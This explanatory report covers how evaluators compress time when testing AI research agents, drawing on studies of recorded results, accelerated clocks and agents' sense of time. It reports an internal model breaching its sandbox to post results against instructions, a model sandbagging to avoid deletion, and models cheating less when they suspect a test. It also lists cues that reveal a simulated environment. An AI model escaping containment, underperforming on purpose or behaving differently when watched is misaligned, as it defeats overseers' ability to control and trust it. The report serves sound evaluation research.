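# Compressing time when simulating long machine learning experiments for AI agents

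## Why tests of research agents shorten experiments, and how

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, reads the results and chooses its next action without a person directing each step. AI companies now give agents machine learning research to do, and evaluators want to know how well the agents do it and whether they behave properly. This is hard to test because a single experiment can train a model for days, and a project can run a series of experiments over weeks. Time compression is any method that lets an agent go through a long experiment in less real time than the experiment would normally take.

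Tests that use only short jobs miss some of what agents do in long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In limited use inside the company, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. In one case, it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's rules called for a submission on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox that should have blocked its access to the outside, then followed the benchmark's rules instead of its instructions. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI concluded that a test should match real use in the length of the work as well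 as in its kind.

### A training run and the research loop

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. This error is called the loss. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands of times. The program logs the loss during the run, usually with the time and the training speed, and the record of loss over the whole run is the loss curve. It tends to fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, with some jitter and occasional spikes.

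Every so often the program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters at that moment. A run can restart from a checkpoint after a crash, and researchers can examine one as a model in its own right. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. Two runs that differ only in their seed end at slightly different losses, so a small gap between two configurations may be noise. (A configuration is the set of choices behind a run, for instance the learning rate, which controls the size of each nudge.)

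In the research loop, an agent plans an experiment, launches it, waits, reads the result and decides what to do next. The waiting is part of the work, since a good researcher uses it to check the unfinished loss curve, stop a run that is going badly and write the code for the next one.

Some arithmetic shows how the loop divides between working and waiting. Take a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the adjustments:

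6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI training, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, the run takes 3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about 3.5 days. If each step covers half a million tokens, the run has 40,000 steps of 7.5 seconds each.

Suppose an agent has two such GPUs and is allowed to try eight configurations to find the best. It runs them two at a time, in four rounds, and the project takes about 14 days. The agent's own thinking may take about four hours in total, so it would spend nearly 99% of the project waiting. An evaluator also learns little from one attempt, because the same agent can do well on one and badly on the next. Running twenty attempts in parallel would occupy 40 GPUs for about two weeks, and would test only one version of the agent on one task.

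### Recorded results, synthetic results and accelerated clocks

A recorded result is the stored output of a real training run. Evaluators train the eight models once, keep the logs, and give the agent the matching log whenever it launches one of the eight. This uses about 670 GPU-hours once instead of at every attempt. The numbers are real, including their random fluctuations. But an agent with a good idea may well ask for a ninth configuration, which has no log.

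A formula, a statistical model or a language model can generate a synthetic result for any configuration the agent proposes, without a training run. But the result may differ from what real training would have produced, in which case an agent can reason well from it and still reach a false conclusion about machine learning.

An accelerated clock shortens the wait for an experiment without changing its results. The test environment keeps its own clock, and when the agent can only wait, the environment moves that clock forward to the next event, such as the end of a run. The environment reports this simulated time to the agent, and three and a half days of it can pass in a moment of wall-clock time, which is time in the real world.

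Recorded and synthetic results remove the computation, while an accelerated clock removes the waiting. An evaluator who wants to be rid of both has to combine them, as the 14-day project shows:

| Set-up | Training per attempt | Wall-clock time | Time the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training | 670 GPU-hours | 14 days | 14 days |
| Accelerated clock, real training | 670 GPU-hours | 14 days | 14 days |
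| Recorded or synthetic results, released on the real schedule | none | 14 days | 14 days |
| Recorded or synthetic results, returned at once | none | a few hours | a few hours |
| Recorded or synthetic results with an accelerated clock | none | a few hours | 14 days |

An accelerated clock saves no time by itself, because it cannot skip to the end of a run whose result does not exist yet. Returning stored results immediately saves the 14 days but changes the skills the agent needs, because it no longer has a reason to stop a bad run early or plan around the wait. Evaluators need both methods to make the run take 14 days on the agent's clock without waiting that long themselves.

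### Shrinking the experiment instead

The usual alternative is to make the experiment itself smaller. Cutting the model to 10 million parameters and the text to 200 million tokens reduces the computation ten-thousandfold, so a run would take 30 seconds at the same speed. (It would actually take longer, because small models use a GPU less efficiently.) Everything the agent sees is then real, but the task is different. The agent no longer has to choose eight configurations carefully, as it does when each run takes 3.5 days, because it can try hundreds and keep the best. The learning rate that suits the small model also may not suit the large one.

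Time-limited research benchmarks make this trade. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research engineering tasks, each with a machine holding one to six GPUs. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the scores themselves no longer matter much. It still matters that whether humans or agents scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

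Agents also submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which is a large advantage when results come back quickly but a much smaller one when each result takes days. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have a smaller scope, clearer objectives and shorter feedback loops than real research. Time compression is meant to keep the long feedback loop without the real wait. The remaining option is to run the test in real time, and evaluators have run research tests that last six days.

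### Cues and evaluation awareness

Shrinking has a clear advantage over compression because it fakes nothing. A compressed experiment contains faked elements that the agent may notice. These can act as cues, which are features of the environment from which an agent could infer that it is in a test. Some cues would be obvious to any engineer, such as a loss curve with no jitter or a checkpoint that appears in the log but will not load. Others require a little arithmetic, which an agent able to plan the run could also do. For example, if the 3.5-day run finishes within a minute, the GPU would have had to perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about 5,000 times its normal speed.

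Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is or may be in a test. An evaluator who searches transcripts for the word "test" will miss most of it, because models rarely state it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open-weight models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested real use or an evaluation, and averaged the differences in a model's internal activity between the two prompts in each pair. The average gave them a direction along which they could score any new prompt. In every model, at the best layer, that score separated benchmark prompts from ordinary user requests clearly better than chance (above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet when another model read the six models' answers for signs of awareness, it found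 none in at least 93.9% of them. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6. In UK government testing, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

An agent's awareness that it is being tested can come from the environment or from the task. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two and measure them separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Environment-driven awareness comes from things like tool outputs that look fake. Task-driven awareness comes from the request, for example when someone asks the agent for high-stakes work that models rarely get in practice. Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven awareness need not spoil a test. If the agent would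 meet the same request in real use, it would be suspicious there too, and the test would still represent its behaviour. This argument does not apply to a fake-looking log, which occurs only in the test.

There is some disagreement about which cause matters more. In a survey of open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness correlated with the plausibility of the task, not the realism of the scenario. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that even small mismatches between test and production can produce awareness. They can both be right, but the warning about mismatches matters more for time compression. Training eight small language models is a very ordinary research request, so if the agent in the 14-day project grows suspicious, the environment is probably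 the cause. More reasoning also seems to make suspicion more likely. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), versions of three models that reason at length before answering showed 9 to 31 percentage points more awareness than the plain versions, and picked out details such as an "unusually structured specification".

### What an agent can do and what it chooses to do

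How much a cue harms a test depends on what the test measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a model can do, from propensities, how it tends to behave. Knowing a model's capabilities is not enough to know its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, when they differed in traits such as risk aversion.

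A capability test of the 14-day project might check whether the agent finds the best configuration in eight runs. An agent that works out that the logs are recordings still has to choose the right eight runs and read the curves correctly, and the knowledge helps little with either. A propensity test might check whether the agent, short of time on day 12, reports a failed run honestly, or whether it kills a colleague's job to free a GPU. Here the same knowledge directly affects the behaviour being measured, because an agent that knows the colleague does not exist faces a different choice. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the worst case, in which a deceptive model that knows it is being tested appears benign until deployment.

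Capability tests can also give misleading results, because a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. But a model sandbags only if it has a motive to do badly, whereas almost any motive could lead it to behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

There is decent evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, but less evidence on how much. The most direct comes from Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which describes experiments with OpenAI's models. Covert misbehaviour rose when the experimenters removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and fell when they inserted such remarks. More recently, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's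 Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts the model to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the top of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The cue was also explicit, and neither experiment tried anything as subtle as a wrong date in a log file.

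Suspecting a test does not always make a model more cautious. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the situation as a test of its abilities than when it treated it as a test of its limits. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a suspicious agent is behaving more cautiously than usual and correct the result by a fixed amount. Some researchers doubt that the effect is large, including Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, whose 2026 paper is titled *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

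The question is open for the newest models. Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's own documentation, which reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic, cheema complains, gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went or how far.

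## How agents handle experiments that take real time

Evaluators can avoid compressing time by letting a research project run for days. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

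### Six days on an unpublished question

The study used research questions from two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The first was how to measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, loses accuracy because the incoming data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source agent program called OpenClaw, worked on each question. It had a virtual machine, access to the open web, $3,000 of model credits and further credits for renting GPUs. It also had five days, which the researchers later extended to six, and could check its spending and remaining time whenever it wanted.

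The personality paper got 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper got 1 ("strong reject"). The agents had handled the engineering well. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of GPU-hours with almost no human help. The reviewers objected to the small, hand-picked or artificial data and to conclusions that did not follow from it. They may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. But the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either, in about fifteen rounds of revision.

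The agents used their time badly. In the personality run, the agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. In the TabPFN run, the agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It never changed direction again, though it had more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this by forbidding agents to start writing in the first 48 hours, but a second agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.

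Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have a poor idea of what they can do in an hour. The agents learned from text written by people, and they do not seem to realise that, unlike a person, they can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. The study does not report how much of the six days was spent waiting for jobs, but some of the waits were long. The last experiment in the personality run occupied three GPUs for nine hours.

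To check that OpenClaw was not the cause, the researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and added a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Opus had not spent all its money, so neither agent had matched its work to both budgets.

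Including the two pilots, the study had only five runs. Each run lasted days, and experts then needed days to grade the results.

Long projects do not always stall as these did. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) reports 153 runs by 18 models, lasting up to about eight days. The agents had a single number to improve, the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing about 41% of the gap to the human result on the first day and another 41% over the following week.

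Some of that persistence came from outside the model. Whenever the agent got stuck, the test program sent it the goal again with an instruction never to stop, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising of several runs. Each experiment was also quick, so the agent ran hundreds in a week, which is very different from getting two results in a week.

### Jobs that stall while the agent waits

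*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) provides the most detailed observations of how agents handle waiting. The researchers took five award-winning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's own method, but kept the data, the scoring code and the earlier methods that the paper had tried to beat. An agent running on GPT-5 had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model credits to beat those earlier methods. It succeeded in one of 15 runs. Its scores usually stopped improving after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and another $10, the agent spent most of the extra time on retries.

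Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the agent a tool for running jobs in the background, so that it could start several at once and check on them repeatedly (polling). In one task, the agent launched three training jobs, assumed from their empty logs that they had failed, cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and scored zero. Across the five tasks, the average score was 13% of what the papers' own methods achieved, compared with 39% without the tool. Each task had only one run with the tool and three without it, and scores varied a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

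The agents also made the opposite mistake and waited for jobs that had already stalled or crashed. In one run, the log kept showing the same line, and the agent checked it in more than 55 messages over ten minutes without concluding that the training had stalled. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The log had stopped growing at 12:57. Garikaparthi and colleagues list six checks between 20:46 and 22:13, and the file had the same size and timestamp at each one. The agent remarked that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably waiting in a buffer.

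These are striking examples from older models, so they do not show how common such mistakes are, but they do suggest how the mistakes happen. The agents checked whether a process existed and whether the GPU was busy, and a hung job can pass both checks. They did not check whether the log had changed by a plausible amount for the time that had passed.

The two studies disagree about what holds agents back. On two tasks in ResearchGym, the agent still did worse than the earlier methods after the researchers told it the core idea of the missing method and it got the idea working. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore blame execution more than ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found that execution was good but judgment was poor. The difference in models may explain most of this disagreement, since Opus 4.8 is much newer than GPT-5. If so, the crude mistakes with background jobs will become rarer,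 while the poor use of a six-day budget may last longer.

### Telling the time from text

A language model has no internal clock, and the tokens it reads and writes don't record how long they took to produce. In an example from *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre GPU, 8 seconds through a provider's online service or 20 seconds on a consumer GPU.

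While an agent waits for a command to finish, the model computes nothing for that agent. The model then processes the command's output, whether the command took a second or three days. The agent can therefore learn the time only from text that contains it, such as a timestamp in a log, the date on a file or the output of a clock command.

Garikaparthi tested how well models manage without such text, using 68 tasks that included coding, summarising and creative writing. GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, first estimated how many seconds each task would take them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, because both predicted human-scale times for work that took them seconds. The two open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no significant relation to the real durations.

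In the next experiment, the four models predicted which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat simple rules of thumb, they were right 46% to 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. In 11 of the pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of these right. Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty. The sample is small, and the other three models scored close to chance on the same pairs.

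Estimates made after answering were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for answers that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for answers that took 19. The last experiment used six longer jobs with tools, such as debugging a project with several files. Estimates made before these jobs were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds after runs that had taken ten minutes.

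### Working for a set time

Recent agents do better, partly because their working environment gives them a lot of information about time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The agents were Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The main experiment added one sentence to each task asking the agent to work on it for a set time. Each task was tested with three different times, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours, but only four tasks had one above 8.3 hours.

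In separate experiments, the agents predicted how long a task would take them or estimated how long a finished run had taken. The typical miss in the table is an average factor, so a run that lasts half or twice the requested time counts as a factor of 2.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical miss when working for a set time | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
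| Growth in working time when the request grows 16-fold | 1.9 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Typical miss when forecasting its own runtime | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical miss when recalling a finished run, with time information removed | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |

Fable mostly worked for as long as it estimated the task needed, rather than for the time requested. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about a third of the requested time. It followed requests more closely on open-ended work such as optimisation, where there is always more to improve. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each model in the other company's program, so it comes mainly from the models rather than the programs.

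In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the time "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window", and answered after 15 minutes. It could have checked at any point, but nothing in its reasoning indicated that the time was up.

Astra finished on time far more often, but it did not always spend the time working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks with tools. In 11 of them the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was going over earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Working longer seldom raised the score, and for nearly two thirds of tasks the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

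### Choosing when to check a job

An agent with a job in the background has to decide how long to leave it alone. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, studied this decision by itself. They simulated three maintenance jobs on a computer cluster, with average durations of 35, 45 and 55 seconds. The durations varied randomly by roughly a fifth of the average, so an agent could not simply memorise them. It could sleep for a number of seconds of its choice or check the job, and a check told it only whether the job had finished. Before each new round it saw how many checks it had made in the previous one and how long it had taken. The score, where lower is better, was

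number of checks × exp(delay ÷ true duration)

where the delay is the time between the end of the job and the check that discovered it. Suppose a job takes exactly 35 seconds. An agent that checks at that moment scores 1. One that sleeps for a minute and then checks scores about 2, because its delay is 25 seconds. One that checks every five seconds has no delay but makes seven checks, and scores 7.

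Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with long, cautious waits and shortened them over 12 rounds. GPT-5.1 scored well from the first round. Qwen3-next slept for 60 seconds every time, which worked only because none of the jobs took much longer than that. She and colleagues conclude that models can learn to time their waits. But their prompt had suggested starting cautiously and then waiting less, so the experiment mostly tested whether models can carry out that plan rather than whether they would think of it.

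The result does not apply well to machine learning research. For a training run of 3.5 days, this formula would treat one extra check as equal to leaving the finished run unnoticed for 58 hours. But a check uses only a few hundred tokens, while leaving GPUs idle for 58 hours is expensive. A check on a training run also returns a partial loss curve, which helps the agent decide whether to continue the run. The simulated jobs involved no such decision.

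### Whether an agent would notice a shortened wait

If models cannot sense time passing, an evaluator should be able to cut a wait from days to seconds without the agent noticing. No experiment described here tested this directly. In the closest one, AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko showed each agent its own finished runs of 23 tasks and asked how long each run had taken. Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the truth when it saw the usual transcript. When the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit signs of time, its estimates were off by a factor of 5.4.

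Much of that error came from ten short science questions. On the other 13 tasks, which involved tools, the agents were still within a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 without the time information. They could presumably judge from the amount of work in the transcript. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the correlation between the number of events in a transcript and the real runtime was 0.91 for Claude Code but only 0.52 for Codex.

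An agent can't tell from the length of its transcript how long it waited for a job, because a command that waits adds one call and one result however long it takes. An agent with only its transcript to go on could notice that three hours of coding had supposedly taken three days, but not that a supposedly three-day training run had taken a minute. Agents' weak sense of time therefore makes them less likely to notice that a test is compressed, especially during long waits, where compression saves the most time.

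This protection disappears if the agent runs a single clock command. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents a tool that reported elapsed time, the agents' time estimates became almost exact. An agent needs no sense of time to notice that the clock advanced only a minute during a supposed 3.5-day run. The evaluator can make the clock report simulated time, but then every other source of time the agent can check has to match, including file dates, timers in the agent's own programs and the dates that web servers send.

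Agents in the shadow evaluations often checked their remaining time, and many in AgentTime's early studies searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues, who reported that agents apparently from OpenAI's internal runs had used an external "heartbeat" signal to work out when their runs would end. Such an agent might well find a clock that the evaluator had forgotten.

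Capable agents also check the random variation between training runs. The estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a training run with the same seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPUs do not calculate in exactly the same way each time. An environment that returned the same stored log for both training runs would fail this check, which does not depend on a clock.

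An agent can also read the clock and draw the wrong conclusion, as Opus 4.5 did with the log that had stopped at 12:57. Cheng and colleagues, whose work Ofengenden and Andriushchenko summarise, similarly found that agents often failed to judge whether their information was out of date even when they had timestamps. Agents might therefore miss errors in an evaluator's simulated clock for a while. It would be unwise to rely on this, since agents are getting better at tracking time and a test that depends on their weakness would fail first with the most capable ones.

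### What a test without waiting leaves out

If a test returns every result immediately, none of the waiting behaviour described above can occur. An agent cannot cancel a job after 52 minutes if the job has already finished, or spend an evening watching a log that has stopped updating. An agent prone to these mistakes would therefore get the same score as one that is not.

Bringing back a delay would only partly solve this. A delay, whether real or on a simulated clock, would give the agent something to wait for and make it choose when to check. But the worst waits in ResearchGym came from jobs that hung or crashed. Logs from successful runs contain no such jobs, so the evaluator would have to add some and decide how often they occur.

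To test whether an agent stops bad runs early, a simulation needs a log that fills up gradually as well as a delay, and an unpromising run has to use up something the agent could use elsewhere. There is little evidence on how well agents make this decision. Prime Intellect mentions that some models killed runs far too soon in its earlier experiments, and it designed its rules partly to prevent that. Neither AgentTime nor *Learning to Wait* measured this skill, though it is probably the most important waiting skill when a run takes days.

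How much a test loses by leaving all this out depends on its purpose. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, and an agent could get both equally wrong with instant results. Kirgis and colleagues think that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. A test of research judgment may therefore lose fairly little by removing the wait, provided the agent still has a believable deadline to plan around. Without a deadline, it could not make decisions such as abandoning a 42-hour exploration after five hours.

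The loss is greater for a test of how an agent behaves when nobody is watching. Astra's habit of sleeping until the requested time was up is a small example. It may be harmless, since the user asked for a full hour of work and the task was apparently finished. It matters more if the agent then lets the user believe it worked for the whole hour. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave testing whether agents tell users when they have finished early to future work.

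## Returning recorded training results: tables of finished runs

A tabular benchmark is a table of recorded results for every configuration in a fixed set, so that looking up a result can replace a training run. Researchers built such tables years before AI agents did research, to compare search algorithms using little compute.

### NAS-Bench-101

*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) was the first such table for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design. All its networks sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes and have the same overall skeleton. They differ only in the block that the skeleton repeats, which is a graph with at most seven nodes and nine connections. Each inner node performs one of three operations.

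After removing invalid graphs and duplicates that compute the same thing, Ying and colleagues had 423,624 designs. They trained each design three times, with different random starting values, for each of 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs (passes through the training images). This came to about 5 million trained models and over 100 years of computation on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. For each model, the table lists the training time, the number of parameters, and the accuracy on the training images, the validation images (used to guide the search) and the test images (used for the final score).

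NNI's *Example Usages of NAS Benchmarks*, part of the documentation for an open-source toolkit, prints a complete entry. The search program submits a block with five operations and asks for 108 epochs. The block's graph identifies the entry, which holds three runs:

| Stored run | Validation accuracy at epoch 54 | Validation accuracy at epoch 108 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77.76% | 92.42% | 1,769 s |
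| Second | 82.91% | 92.46% | 1,768 s |
| Third | 81.16% | 93.05% | 1,769 s |

Under the rules that Ying and colleagues recommend, the program receives one of the three recorded results at random, which imitates the random variation between real runs. The program also adds the recorded training time to a running total and must stop when the total reaches a limit. The lookup takes milliseconds but uses half an hour of the search's simulated time. The program's score is the gap between the average test accuracy of the design it chose and that of the best design in the table, which is 94.32%.

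The table has separate runs for the four lengths because, as the halfway accuracies show, a run's accuracy partway through is a poor guide to its final result. The learning rate falls to zero over the course of a run, so a 108-epoch run is still making large, noisy changes to its weights at epoch 36. A search program can use a short run to save compute, but it can't watch a long run and stop it early, because the table has no full learning curves.

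Ying and colleagues used the table to run each of several search algorithms 500 times, with up to 10 million simulated seconds (115 days) per search. With real training, this would have taken over 900 TPU-years. Adding up training times is enough to simulate the clock for a search that runs one experiment at a time, but a simulation of parallel jobs also has to make them finish in the right order.

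### The same method in 2026

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSYS-HPOBench*, recorded 364,450 configurations of seven systems built around language models, including agents, document-search systems and the software that serves models to users. The measurements used about 94,900 GPU-hours. These are runs of finished models, not training runs, but the queries work in much the same way. A configuration sets 12 to 23 options, such as how many documents to retrieve. The query returns the recorded performance, the costs (such as seconds or tokens) and the log. The sample code starts with a budget of 3,600 and repeats two steps until the budget is gone:

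1. look up a configuration;
2. add its recorded cost to the total spent.

In a demonstration, Wu and colleagues ran five search algorithms ten times each on three of the systems. This took a few hours, compared with about 11 days on the real systems. Random search did best on two of the three systems.

Unlike NAS-Bench-101, this table has gaps. The systems have far too many possible configurations to measure them all, so the table holds between about 90 and 1,070 for each workload. When a requested configuration is missing, the software returns the result of the most similar one in the table. Wu and colleagues chose not to fill the gaps with a surrogate model, which would predict the missing results from the recorded ones, because they think surrogates affect realism unpredictably.

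### When a fitted model beats the table

A surrogate can be more accurate than the table it learned from. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (Zela, Siems and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind NAS-Bench-301, tested this on NAS-Bench-101, which records three accuracies for each design. Using one of the three to predict the average of the other two gave an average error of 0.45 percentage points. A neural network surrogate, trained on the same single results to predict accuracy from the design, had an average error of 0.34 points. The network did better than the table once it had learned from about 21,500 designs, 5% of the total.

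The reason is that a recorded accuracy combines the design's true average with random variation from one run. The table stores each design's result separately, so that variation stays in the entry. Similar designs tend to have similar accuracy, so a model fitted to thousands of them can average out much of the variation.

If single runs of a design vary with variance σ², the table's error has variance σ² + σ²/2. The first term comes from noise in the table's entry, and the second from noise in the average of the other two runs. Even a perfect predictor would still have the σ²/2 in its error. If the noise is roughly normal, a perfect predictor's error would be about 0.26 points, smaller than the table's by a factor of √3. The surrogate therefore achieved a bit more than half of the possible improvement. Zela and colleagues note that the table would become competitive again with enough repeats.

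In a test of research agents, this noise matters more for grading than for what the agent sees. A real run would also have given the agent a single noisy result, so a noisy table entry is realistic. But an evaluator who uses single runs to decide which of eight configurations is best may reward luck. It is better to show the agent one run and grade its choice on the average of several, as Ying and colleagues did.

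### What language models have scored

*Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of 6,561 network designs and let it look up the recorded results of ten, one after another. The best design it found ranked between 8th and 61st, depending on the attempt. The best of ten random picks would rank about 600th on average.

They also tried NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 designs with results on three image collections. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) gives scores for two later searches that use language models, along with the best design in the table and ResNet, a standard human design:

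| Search | Designs looked up | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | none | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| GPT-4 (Zheng and colleagues) | 10 | 93.79% | 70.91% | 44.96% |
| LLMatic | 2,000 | 94.26% | 71.62% | 45.87% |
| CoLLM-NAS | 100 | 94.37% | 73.44% | 46.79% |
| Best in the table | all | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

GPT-4 chose architectures about as good as ResNet, while CoLLM-NAS nearly reached the maximum with 100 lookups. The method built around the language model affects the results. In *Improving LLM-based Global Optimization with Search Space Partitioning* (2025), a language model that searched the whole table by itself soon stopped improving but did better when an algorithm directed it to one region at a time.

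*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) has the table closest to the 14-day project. It records results from over a million GPU-hours of language-model experiments, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 20 billion tokens of text. An agent gets one to five lookups to choose settings such as learning rate and batch size. Its score is its regret, the gap between its result and the best one as a fraction of the range between best and worst, so 0 is perfect. On the two tasks that involved tuning training settings, GPT-5, Gemini and o4-mini all had a regret above 0.25. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.247 over all four tasks, and 0.035 after training on the table's smaller experiments.

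In one example, the agent had to choose a learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The untrained agent reasoned that more text calls for a higher learning rate and picked the highest available, 0.0055. The trained agent also considered that larger models need lower rates, and chose 0.00195.

### Whether the answers were memorised

These tables are public, so a model could score well by remembering a few facts. Ying and colleagues printed the best design in their paper, and papers on NAS-Bench-201 list its maximum scores, so a model that remembers them would know when to stop searching. Memorising all of NAS-Bench-101 would be much harder, but an agent with web access could download the full table of about 2 gigabytes from Google Research.

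*Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) acknowledges that benchmarks may be in the model's training data and argues that hiding the benchmarks' details from the model lowers the risk. Guo and colleagues removed dataset names for the same reason.

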